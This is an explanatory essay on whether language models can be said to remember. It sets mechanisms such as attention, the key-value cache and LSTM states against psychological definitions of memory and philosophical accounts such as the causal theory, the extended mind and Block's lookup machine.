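# Functional and mechanistic claims about memory in language models

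## How a language model uses preceding text, and what psychologists mean by memory

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Researchers often say that these models have short-term or working memory, or that they recall something from earlier in a text. Some mean only that the model behaves as a system with a memory would. Others mean that some part inside it stores information and later retrieves it in a particular way. Both groups borrow terms that already had meanings in psychology.

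Suppose a language model reads "Paul has a guitar. Ann has a bike.", then some filler about drinking a cup of coffee and going for a walk, and then the unfinished sentence "Paul has a". It predicts "guitar", which raises the question of whether it remembered. The example comes from Janik's *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), which used texts of this kind to test GPT-J, an open model with about six billion adjustable numbers. Janik counted a prediction as correct when the model gave the right noun a higher probability than every other noun. He also shuffled the names and objects between runs, so a general association between the name Paul and guitars could not explain the result.

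### Predicting the next token

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For GPT-J most common words are single tokens. A rarer word can take several: "sparrow" may become "sp" and "arrow", as Armeni, Honey and Linzen note in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022). The model's output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in the older model GPT-2), given everything that came before:

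$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

To produce longer text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the existing text and runs the model again on the result.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, training sets the weights by going through an enormous body of text and adjusting them slightly, example by example, so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so processing the sentences about Paul doesn't change them. If someone deletes the two opening sentences and runs the model again, the model retains nothing about this Paul and his guitar.

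Whether a language model does anything worth calling remembering depends on how it computes its predictions. The argument that a program cannot remember anything because it only predicts tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This is the mistake of treating the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

### Attention, step by step

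GPT-J and nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer does most of its computation at each position separately. Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another.

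It starts by computing three further vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) offers an intuitive gloss. The query stands for what information a position needs, the key for what a position has to offer, and the value for the content it contributes. The comparison itself is arithmetic. The model multiplies the query at the current position, number by number, with the key at an earlier position, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vector's length. This gives a score $s_i$ for each earlier position $i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

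$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

(These attention weights are computed afresh for every text. They are a different thing from the fixed weights that training sets.)

Suppose the model has reached the last "a" of "Paul has a", and only three earlier positions matter: "guitar", "bike" and "coffee", with scores of 4, 1 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, about 60, gives weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The value from "guitar" therefore gets about nine-tenths of the weight in the output vector, and later steps of the network can turn that vector into a high probability for "guitar".

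Nothing in the word "guitar" itself connects it with Paul, so something else must make it score higher than "bike". An earlier layer could mix some information from "Paul" into the vector at "guitar", so that the key there matches a query that also carries information from "Paul". Real models have many layers, each with several attention operations (called heads) side by side; the original transformer had eight heads per layer. Researchers have to look inside a given trained model to find out which layers and heads do this job, if any do it this way.

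Vaswani and colleagues also set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. What the model computes at "guitar" therefore cannot depend on anything after it.

### The key-value cache

Since the keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, as *Lexico* (2024) points out, software can compute them once and keep them in a key-value cache. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache. After that it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the token's query with all the stored keys. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), for a text of $L$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the computation for each new token grows with $NL^2$ if the model recomputes everything and with $NL$ if it keeps the cache.

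The software can recompute everything in the cache from the text, even though the cache looks like the natural candidate for the model's memory. The cache is a physical store that fills up as the text comes in, and the model reads from it at every step. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the text alone is enough in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026). They had six small models write 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once by feeding in the whole text at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

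But the rebuilding has to follow the original procedure. Qasim and colleagues also tried a quicker method that recomputes keys and values from the vectors entering each layer. It was exact on five of the models. On Gemma 3-4B, where most layers attend only to a moving window of recent text, the method ignored the window, and accuracy on a sentence-completion test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance level.

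A second complication is that computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The cached and uncached computations add things up in different orders, which is why they are equivalent "in principle". Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models on school mathematics problems with 16-bit numbers and found that the two computations produced different texts every time, even with no randomness in choosing tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the differences in chosen tokens disappeared. Qasim and colleagues saw no such differences at 16 bits, perhaps because their outputs were much shorter and their hardware and number format were different. A tiny numerical change alters the text only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, and a longer output has more near-ties. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about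 engineering, but both treat the cached and uncached computations as mathematically the same.

A model can predict "guitar" with or without a cache, and no one can tell from the prediction alone whether it used one. Anyone who says that the model remembers because it has a cache must then explain why the same model does not remember when it produces the same word with the cache switched off. One reply is that the retrieval matters, and how long the stored numbers last between steps is a detail. Without a cache, the model still computes a key and a value for "guitar" and looks them up, but it then discards them and computes them again for the next token.

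### Models that compress the past

The contrast is sharper with an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates an internal state with a fixed number of values at each step. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) traces the name to simple recurrent networks, whose weights serve as long-term memory and whose activations, passed from step to step, serve as short-term memory. It describes the LSTM's "memory cells" as an intermediate kind of storage.

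When an LSTM reaches "Paul has a", any information it still has about the guitar is in its state, along with any it has about Ann, the bike, the coffee and the walk. It does not process the first sentence again. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that the text can grow without limit but the state cannot, so more and more information has to fit into the same space. The LSTM that Armeni and colleagues studied had states of 1,840 numbers, whether it had read ten words or a thousand. A transformer's cache instead grows with each token, by 136 kilobytes in Gemma 3-4B, and keeps a separate entry for each one.

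An LSTM's state can also be rebuilt by rereading the text from the start, but it doesn't keep earlier items separate. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "addressability" for the ability to select a particular piece of the past by itself. A transformer has addressability by design, whereas a fixed-size state may carry some influence from every earlier word without having it.

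The transformer architecture does not produce recall without training, though. Armeni and colleagues found no retrieval at all in a transformer with random weights.

Many recent models combine the two approaches. Tan and colleagues classified 27 documented releases from the first nine months of 2026 and found that 17 mix different kinds of layer. In some, such as Kimi K3, three layers with a fixed-size state alternate with one attention layer. All eleven strong open-weight models they compared in September kept at least some layers that can look up individual tokens. When a model mixes kinds of layer, a question about how it stores preceding text may have different answers for different layers.

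### Four things called memory

People use the word "memory" for at least four things in language models and the systems around them, and a lot of disagreement about whether models have memory comes from people not saying which one they mean.

| Called "memory" | What it is | When it changes | What it holds about Paul's guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers set by training | During training; normally fixed afterwards | Nothing about this Paul, though much about guitars |
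| Context | The text the model receives or has already produced | With every new token | The sentence itself, word for word |
| Key-value cache | Saved keys and values for the context | With every new token; deleted when no longer needed | Numbers computed from the sentence |
| External notes | Files or databases outside the model, which software copies back into the prompt | Whenever the software writes to them | The fact, if the software saved it |

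When a chatbot asks about a guitar that a user mentioned a week earlier, it is usually relying on notes stored outside the model. Software saves a line of text from the first conversation and adds it to the prompt of the later one, where the model uses it like any other text.

Researchers differ on what counts as memory in a language model. Janik suggests that the weights are an analogue of human long-term memory and looks for short-term memory in how predictions depend on the context. Tan and colleagues reserve "contextual memory" for information inside the model that depends on the current input, which excludes both the weights and external databases. In the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues criticize the term as often ambiguous. They exclude the weights from the original training and any notes supplied through the prompt. They count the cache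 as memory, but call it "implicit" because it is a by-product of the computation and has no separate controls for reading and writing. The survey also covers experimental designs that keep adjusting some of their parameters during use. The first row of the table needs a qualification for these designs.

The type of model tested also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further, on example conversations and human judgements of its answers, to follow instructions. Many chat models now also produce a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so if it contains the line "Paul: guitar", the fact appears in two places, and the second is much closer to the question. Janik avoided chat models because a wrong answer from one might mean that it had misunderstood the instructions.

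### Memory in people

Psychologists usually divide human memory by how long it lasts and what it is for. Short-term memory holds a little information briefly. Finley's review, *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025), puts its duration at about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and its capacity at around four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that the person treats as one. An older and more famous estimate was seven chunks. A person who had really drunk a coffee and gone for a walk before finishing the sentence about Paul would be using long-term memory. One part of long-term memory is episodic memory, which holds particular events at a time and place, such as having read about Paul this morning. Another part, semantic memory, holds facts and general knowledge that are not tied to a particular event.

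Working memory is harder to define. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* notes that researchers often use the term inconsistently and interchangeably with short-term memory. Most accounts agree that working memory lets a person change the information they are holding in mind. For example, someone who hears "Paul gives Ann the guitar and takes her bike" needs only short-term memory to repeat the sentence, but needs working memory to keep track of who now has what.

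Work on language models often refers to two findings about people. One is the serial position effect, which *The synaptic correlates of serial position effects in sequential working memory* describes as better performance for items at the beginning of a sequence (primacy) and at the end (recency), so a graph of recall against position is U-shaped.

The other concerns forgetting. Decay is the fading of a memory through the passage of time alone. Interference occurs when other material competes with the memory or distorts it. According to *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference*, both sides of this long-running debate accept that interference occurs but disagree about whether decay does. *Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory* describes the dispute as still unresolved.

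The distinction between decay and interference does not carry over neatly to attention. In the toy calculation, raising the score of "bike" from 1 to 3 lowers the weight on "guitar" from 0.91 to about 0.71, which looks like interference from a rival. If "guitar" stays at 4 but is weighed against 100 filler words that score 1 each, its weight drops to about 0.17, which looks like decay. But this drop does not depend on elapsed time, and an hour's pause before the last sentence would not change it. Both drops come from the same division, because the weights must add up to one. A trained model may use larger scores, or scores that depend on distance, so the figures cannot be used to predict how GPT-J behaves. Still, the calculation shows that a pattern resembling human forgetting can have a very different cause from the one psychologists had in mind.

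Psychologists have long argued about how much behaviour can show about inner memory stores. Finley describes one tradition that divides memory into systems and another that emphasises processes. Those who favour separate systems point to cases where brain damage impairs one task and spares another. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* notes that people can repeat the nonsense word "blontestaping" on first hearing it, so they cannot simply be reactivating something already in long-term memory. Because of arguments like these, "short-term memory" in psychology can mean a kind of performance or the system that is supposed to explain it, and the term remained ambiguous when researchers applied it to machines.

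In Millière and Buckner's sense, a mechanism in a language model would be an organised set of parts inside the network whose activity produces the behaviour. On the functional reading, the model remembered that Paul has a guitar if its prediction depends on the earlier sentence in the right way, so that changing "guitar" to "drum" in that sentence would have changed the prediction to "drum", whatever process inside the model produced it. On the mechanistic reading, the model remembered only if identifiable parts of it kept the information and used it in the prediction through the kind of process that "memory" is supposed to name.

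## Definitions of memory and what each counts as a memory

Most published definitions of memory mention both a mechanistic element, storing something, and a functional one, having an effect on behaviour. They differ in how much of each they require. These seemingly small differences determine whether a model that correctly predicts Paul's guitar counts as having remembered anything.

### Definitions written for language models

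Janik uses the term "effective memory" for keeping track of the facts already in a story, which a storyteller must do to avoid contradicting them. He defines a model's memory in terms of its probabilities for the next token. He does not mean a physical subsystem, because a transformer has no part dedicated to memory and has access to the whole preceding text whenever it computes a probability. He argues that memory in such a model can be identified, if at all, only in a functional sense.

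The model passes the test in his experiments only if it gives the right noun a higher probability than every other noun, which is stricter than the general idea of keeping track. Suppose the sentence about Paul raises the probability of "guitar" from 0.001 to 0.2, but "car" gets 0.25. The sentence has clearly influenced the prediction, but the model still fails the test.

Armeni and colleagues define short-term memory as "the ability to store and access recent past context for processing". Of the two designs they studied, an LSTM could do this with its memory cells, and a transformer could do it by reusing its internal representations of earlier tokens. But they argue that having these mechanisms is not enough for a model to have memory. Training sets the weights that control what a model represents and what it later retrieves, and they expect training to produce retrieval only if predicting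 the next word requires it. Their transformer with random weights retrieved nothing, which fits this view. Their wording is inconsistent, though, because right after saying that the mechanisms alone don't amount to memory, they ask whether a model uses "this memory capacity", which suggests that even an untrained model has one.

The word "store" also sounds more mechanistic than most of their evidence, which is behavioral. They changed the lists of words, observed how the predictions changed, and inferred storage from the results. The main exception is an experiment in which they scrambled the attention weights.

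Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory as a persistent state that is written during training or use, that the system can later address, and that stably influences outputs. They wanted a definition that would make experiments comparable. They complain that researchers mix up different kinds of memory and disagree about whether a document that software fetches for a model belongs to its external memory or its context. Their definition deliberately doesn't tie memory to any one physical part. Instead, they record where the state is, how long it lasts, how it is written and how the system reaches it.

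Weights, caches and outside databases can all qualify. A database counts only once something from it enters the computation and affects the output reproducibly. Zhang and colleagues then sort memories by what the behaviour depends on:

- If the model can still answer with search and tools off and nothing relevant in the prompt, the memory is parametric, meaning that it is in the weights.
- If the model can use the information only while it is in the context or cache, the memory is contextual.
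- If the answer depends on documents that a search returns, and the model can cite them, the memory is external.
- If the system has to replay events from earlier turns or sessions to stay consistent, the memory is episodic.

The definition sets no minimum duration for "persistent", so weights that last for years and a cache that lasts for minutes both count and differ only in degree.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower definition in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They consider only working memory, which they describe as the capacity to store and manipulate internal representations "without externalizing them". They define it this way because they see a flaw in earlier tests of language models. In the N-back task, a person sees items one after another and has to say whether the current item matches the one N steps before. The person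 has to keep the earlier item in mind because it is no longer visible. A language model given this task can look back at the earlier items because they are all still in its context.

Huang and colleagues therefore test models only on information that never appears in the input. They call reasoning traces, scratchpads and external databases an "architectural bypass", and compare them to calculators, which have not stopped schools from testing arithmetic. But their argument supports only a weaker requirement, that the model can't look back at the information after seeing it. A digit span test, where a person hears a series of numbers and repeats it, tests memory because the person can't hear the numbers again. The N-back tests are flawed because the model can look back, and a test could prevent that while still showing the model the item first.

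*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) treats memory as the information about a text held in the vector that the final layer produces at the last token. Badger trained a second network to reconstruct texts of 512 tokens from this vector. It recovered about 5.0% of the tokens from ordinary next-token transformers, 4.7% from untrained ones, and about a third from a transformer trained to reproduce its whole input. Badger's explanation is that a next-token model sees all of the text and usually needs only a few earlier words for each prediction, so training doesn't require it to store the whole text in one vector. On this definition, a model can reliably predict the next word and still have almost no memory.

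### The causal theory of remembering

Philosophers have a much older definition of memory in people. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed it in their 1966 paper *Remembering*, partly to explain how remembering an event differs from remembering what someone said about it. *Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) quotes its three conditions. To remember a car accident, a person must now represent the accident, within certain limits of accuracy. The person must also have observed it, and that experience must have produced a state in them, or a series of states, that later helps produce the present representation. This lasting state is the memory trace.

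Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, use the example of Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of it in an accident, to explain why the causal theory of memory requires a trace. If Roger then makes up a story about a magic show, and it happens to match the real one in every detail, he is only imagining, even though he was there, because the show played no part in producing the story. If Roger instead described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane describes it back to him afterwards, the show does help to cause what Roger then says, but he has only relearned it. To exclude this second case, the theory requires the causal chain to run through a trace that Roger himself kept.

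Under the theory, Roger can be given extensive reminders and still remember, as long as his own trace is also active. The trace doesn't have to be the only possible route to the answer either. Martin and Deutscher count a cause as "operative" even if something else would have produced the same result without it. For example, a woman can remember an address even if she also has it on a card in her pocket.

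They considered a simpler rule, that the chain must stay inside the person's body, and rejected it with two thought experiments. In the first, a student burns chemistry formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he doesn't remember what he read in the book, only what he put on his palm. In the second, creatures receive a metal box soon after birth and can remember things only while connected to it. They don't ask the box questions but remember as people do, so a trace can be outside the body.

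The causal theory dominated the philosophy of memory for decades, but work in psychology now challenges it. Many researchers think that people partly reconstruct the past when they remember it. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car in poor light and remembers it as blue. After being told that the car was green, the witness later comes to remember it as green. This later recollection is more accurate, but it has the wrong causal history according to the theory. Critics also point out that several experiences can shape a single trace, so it is hard to say which of them the trace preserves. Langland-Hassan defends the theory against this criticism in *Propping up the Causal Theory*.

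### Five systems compared

The table applies these definitions, except Badger's, to five cases involving the sentence "Paul has a guitar". The trained transformer has the sentence in its prompt and predicts "guitar" when asked. The untrained transformer has the same design but random weights. The LSTM is trained and has processed the sentence. The person wrote the sentence in a diary, completely forgot it and is now reading it again. The chatbot's software saved the sentence last week and copies it into today's prompt.

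| System | Janik | Armeni and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer reading its prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, contextual | No | Depends on the cache |
| Untrained transformer | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| LSTM | Yes, when it predicts correctly | Yes, but imprecise | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Person re-reading a forgotten note | Yes, by analogy | Unclear | Yes, external | No | No |
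| Chatbot with saved notes | Yes | Yes, once the note is in the prompt | Yes, external or episodic | No | Depends on what counts as the chatbot |

Only some of these verdicts come from the papers themselves. The others apply a paper's definition to a case it doesn't discuss. For example, Armeni and colleagues tested trained and untrained transformers and an LSTM, but they didn't write about diaries. The columns also differ in scope. Huang and colleagues define only working memory, so something marked "no" in their column could still be another kind of memory.

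The causal theory requires a past experience, so applying it to machines takes an extra assumption. The entries above assume that taking in a text is close enough to experiencing something. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "lived episodic memory" for events that someone personally experienced, with their sensory and emotional context, and states that language models do not have it. If the causal theory is read that strictly, every entry in its column would be "no".

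An untrained transformer is a hard case for Zhang and colleagues' definition of memory. Even with random weights, replacing "guitar" with "drum" in the prompt changes the numbers in the cache, and these change the output probabilities in the same meaningless way on every run. Taken literally, the definition counts this as memory, because the input has written a state that stably influences outputs. However, their sorting rule for contextual memory refers to "usable" information, and a random network cannot use the word "guitar" to answer a question about Paul. The reading that requires usable information is better. Badger found that the last vector of an untrained model held almost as much recoverable text as that of a trained one, which suggests why the presence of information should not be enough to count as memory.

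The LSTM is also a hard case, because Zhang and colleagues word their requirement in two ways. In their summary, a system must be able to *address* a memory, but later they require only that it be able to *read* the memory. An LSTM reads its state at every step but cannot pick out the part about Paul, so it meets the reading requirement but may not meet the addressing one.

It also shows that Huang and colleagues' test doesn't match their argument. When the LSTM reaches the question, it no longer has access to the sentence, so it is in the same position as a person doing the N-back task. But their test would exclude this case because the sentence appeared in the LSTM's input. They themselves suggest trying recurrent networks, which include LSTMs.

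The LSTM is a difficult case for the causal theory because one set of numbers carries the traces of Paul, Ann and the coffee together. Michaelian and Robins take the classical theory to require a distinct trace for each remembered event. They also describe a later version, by the philosopher Sven Bernecker, in which traces can be physically spread out and overlap as long as they transmit the content. An LSTM could qualify under that version.

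Someone who has forgotten about Paul and learns about him again from their own diary isn't remembering him. Most people are sure of this, but the definitions give different answers. The philosopher Hoerl argues that remembering requires something other than the diary entry to ground the person's ability to represent the event. Janik's definition doesn't make this distinction. It requires only that the answer depend correctly on the text, and the reader's answer does, so this counts as memory. It also counts under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which treats the diary as a store that the person can address, so the system with the memory is the person and the diary together. For Armeni and colleagues, the answer depends on what counts as storing. They suggest that their transformers looked up words directly in an "input buffer". If that buffer counts as the model's store, it is hard to see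 why an open page would not count as the reader's.

Usage is also unsettled for the chatbot's notes. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) includes text files, graphs and databases outside the weights under "nonparametric memory", and compares them by what the system writes, where it stores it, and how it retrieves, updates or forgets it. Zhoubian and colleagues, whose survey appeared a few months earlier, instead divide memory into implicit, explicit, persistent and adaptive mechanisms, and observe that the literature has no unified account of how these mechanisms relate.

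### Reading or remembering

The diary suggests a general objection to talk of memory in transformers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* entry observes that people remember things that are not happening now, so memory seems to differ from perception. For a transformer, the sentence about Paul is part of the present input, just like the last word. On this view, the model is reading, like a person who answers questions with the page open, and "memory" is the wrong word because nothing has to survive from one moment to a later one.

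Janik accepts the premise of this objection, since he himself stresses that the model has the whole text at once. His definition still holds because it doesn't require anything to persist. A critic can fairly answer that he has defined something other than memory, such as the consistent use of an input. The objection is a bigger problem for Armeni and colleagues, who say that the model stores things. It doesn't apply to an LSTM, which has no direct access to earlier text.

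#### The reply from the cache

One reply is that software rarely makes a transformer reread its text. Once the keys and values for the prompt are in the cache, the software could delete the prompt and the model would continue exactly as before. So the results of the model's earlier processing do survive, and they are more than a copy of the text. For example, the key at "guitar" may already carry information from "Paul".

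According to the causal theory, a stored trace can produce a result even when another route would have led to the same result. If the cache is on, the stored numbers produce the prediction, even though the software could have rebuilt them from the text. A supporter of the theory can therefore say that the same model remembers in one run and rereads in another, just as a person might remember an address on Monday and look it up on Tuesday. But "the model remembers" is then a claim about how someone ran the model, and nobody can tell from the model's answers whether the claim is true.

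The cache reply also fails for tests like Janik's. He puts the facts, the filler and the unfinished sentence into one prompt and looks at the probabilities for the next token. A transformer normally processes such a prompt in a single pass, which also produces the keys and values it uses to predict "guitar", so the cache holds nothing from an earlier pass. Salehjahromi and colleagues warn against confusing the order of words in the text with the order of computation. "Guitar" comes earlier in the text than the final "a", but the model computes the vectors for both words together, layer by layer. The cache reply does work for a long answer, or for a conversation in which the software keeps the cache between turns.

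#### The reply from the notebook

The other reply is that reading can be a way of remembering. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If an inner process doing the same job would count as part of the mind, they see no good reason to exclude an outer one.

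Many people respond that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street after looking. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*. He answers that one could also describe Inga as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically.

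Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who has 51st Street written in his notebook. He believes something different and walks to a different place. Similarly, two copies of a language model with identical weights but different prompts can predict different words, such as "guitar" and "drum".

For an outside store to count as memory, Clark requires that it be reliably available and regularly used, that its owner trust it more or less automatically, and that the information in it be easy to get at. A book in his home library would fail, and so would searching the web on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find. A prompt is available for as long as the conversation lasts. Whether its information is easy to get at is less certain, since Zhang and colleagues stress that a model can't always use information it can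 "see", particularly in the middle of a long text. Trust is the hardest condition for a prompt to meet. Otto wrote his own notes, but a prompt may contain web pages written by strangers, and a model shouldn't believe all of them.

A more basic limit of the analogy is that it relies on Otto's notebook lasting. Clark and Chalmers can say that he had the belief before he looked because the notebook held the address from one day to the next. A model that receives a single prompt and makes a single prediction has no equivalent earlier period. The notebook case is a good answer to the view that memories must be inside the head or the network, but it doesn't address the objection that this use of "memory" doesn't require anything to last over time.

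The notebook reply is much stronger for the chatbot with saved notes, because the notes survive. But Sutton and Windhorst give a reason for caution. They discuss a case very like that of Roger and Lane and conclude that supporters of the extended mind should also deny that the man remembers, because everything he can report comes from what his friend has just told him. If the language model is supposed to be what remembers, the saved notes correspond to Lane, because the model kept nothing from last week and the software supplies the information about Paul today.

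If the thing that remembers is the whole chatbot, including its database, the notes are more like the metal box, because they are part of the system's normal equipment and the earlier conversation put them there. But the student with the burned palm shows that being part of the system isn't enough. He doesn't count as remembering because he has to read the marks, whereas the creatures remember through their boxes without reading anything. Like the student, the model has to interpret its note, which it receives as text. Clark would reply that automatic reading is no different from Inga's use of her memory, so whether the chatbot remembers depends on whether that reply works for Otto.

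Adams and Aizawa think Clark's argument fails because notebooks and brains work too differently for one science to cover both. Human memory shows regularities such as primacy and recency, and they doubt that people's use of notebooks and other aids would show comparable ones. Clark answers that only empirical research can settle this, and that the brain's own processes may be just as mixed. Language models complicate the dispute because Janik found both primacy and recency in how GPT-J uses its prompt. By that standard, this looks more like human memory than Otto's use of his notebook does. But Adams and Aizawa want to classify processes by their underlying causes, and similar recall curves don't show that the causes are similar.

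## Philosophical arguments over whether the mechanism matters

Adams and Aizawa think people should classify processes by their underlying causes, which is one side of an older dispute about minds. Philosophers on the other side think a mental state is whatever does a certain job. If they are right about memory, anything that does the job of remembering has memory, whether it uses neurons, attention or a notebook.

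### Defining a state by its job

Philosophers call this view functionalism. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007) explains it with an example from car engines. A valve-lifter is anything that lifts the valves in a certain kind of engine, while a camshaft is one particular device for lifting them. "Valve-lifter" is a functional term and "camshaft" is a structural one. Functionalists think words for mental states are functional terms too. On their account, pain is a state that tissue damage tends to cause, and that tends to produce a desire to be rid of it and attempts to get away from the source of the damage.

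A functionalist could similarly define remembering that Paul has a guitar as a state that is caused by reading the sentence, lasts through the filler about coffee, and leads someone who wants to answer to say "guitar". This definition doesn't require neurons, so a machine could meet it.

But the definition does mention a state, which is where functionalism differs from behaviourism. Behaviourists tried to define mental states by what a person would do in given circumstances. According to Block, they thought of a mental state as only a disposition to behave, whereas functionalists think mental states cause behaviour. Functionalists also define each state partly by its relations to other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if they know it is a cone, so a list of stimuli and responses can't define the desire.

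One of Block's examples is a Coke machine that accepts nickels and dimes. It is also a simple example of memory, though he doesn't use it that way. A nickel moves the machine from state S1 to state S2, and its response to the next coin depends on which state it is in. S2 is in effect a record that someone has put in a nickel. The machine must have both states, but they can have any physical nature, such as the position of a lever or a voltage, as long as they relate to the coins, the Cokes and each other in the right way.

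Functionalism therefore supports functional attribution less than the similar names suggest. Functional attribution is the view that a model has a capacity because of what it does with its inputs, whatever happens inside, and it is closer to behaviourism. Janik's definition of memory, for example, includes the text and the resulting probabilities but no state in between.

### Dividing a capacity into simpler ones

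Functional analysis is a way of explaining how something works, whereas functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. The standard account of functional analysis is Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). An explanation of how an assembly line can make a product describes the simpler tasks that its workers and machines can do and how the line organises them. The function of each worker or machine is the task that the explanation relies on. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function in an explanation of circulation is to pump.

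An analysis of how a model recalls Paul's guitar might have four steps: the model links "guitar" with "Paul", keeps the link available during the filler, uses the second "Paul" to select that link, and outputs "guitar". Cummins thinks an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are less sophisticated than the original one and different in type, so that more of the explanation comes from how they are organised. By that standard, "the model recalls the guitar because its memory module recalls guitars" explains almost nothing.

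The four-step analysis describes much more than input and output. Another system might link nothing in advance and search the text from the beginning for Paul only after receiving the question. It could give exactly the same answers, but the analysis would not correctly describe how it works.

Cummins also warns against inferring that a particular part exists because its job gets done. If blood is circulating, something must be circulating it, but that could be an artificial pump instead of a heart. Similarly, if a model correctly predicts "guitar", something carried information from the first sentence to the prediction, but that doesn't show that the model has a memory store.

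The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes the computational level as what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level as the representations and procedures it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level as how hardware or brain tissue carries them out. Knowing the facts at one level doesn't settle those at another.

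Kelly argues that researchers know the training task and hardware of language models well but know much less about their algorithms. The claim that a model has memory is vague without a level of analysis. It could be the computational claim that the model returns the object the text paired with a name, such as Paul, or the algorithmic claim that it does so by comparing a query for that name with a set of keys.

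The dispute over memory in language models is mostly about whether the algorithm matters, since few people insist that memory must consist of neurons. The key-value cache is hard to classify because it looks like an implementation detail, but anyone who defines memory as keeping results for later use will consider it part of the algorithm.

### Block's lookup machine

A famous argument that behaviour isn't enough comes from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981. He wanted to refute the idea that a system is intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all, if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that someone types. His argument goes as follows:

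1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list every one in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in this way.
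4. The machine can therefore respond sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. But all it does is search a list. Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its answers is the programmers'.
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

Block supports the fifth step with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who knows this method would take his brilliant play as evidence that he is brilliant.

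Block rules out only one kind of processing and doesn't require any particular alternative. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians are intelligent if they behave like people but process information differently.

The argument doesn't transfer directly from intelligence to memory, because the machine has to keep track of the first two sentences to find conversations that begin with all three. In another version Block describes, the conversations form a branching tree, and the machine's current place in the tree depends on everything typed so far. Like S2 in the Coke machine, this place is a state that the past produced and that affects later replies. If someone mentions Paul's guitar and asks about it twenty minutes later, the machine answers correctly partly because of this state. So one can agree that the machine has no intelligence and still think it has a memory.

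A better test case for memory is a table that receives the whole text at once, as GPT-J does in Janik's experiments. Each entry is a complete text with the right next word beside it. Changing "guitar" to "drum" in the text changes the table's answer, so the table passes the functional test. But nothing in the table is specifically about Paul, and if the filler mentions tea instead of coffee, the answer comes from a separate entry. Many people would not call this remembering, and if they are right, behaviour isn't enough for memory either.

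#### The size of the table

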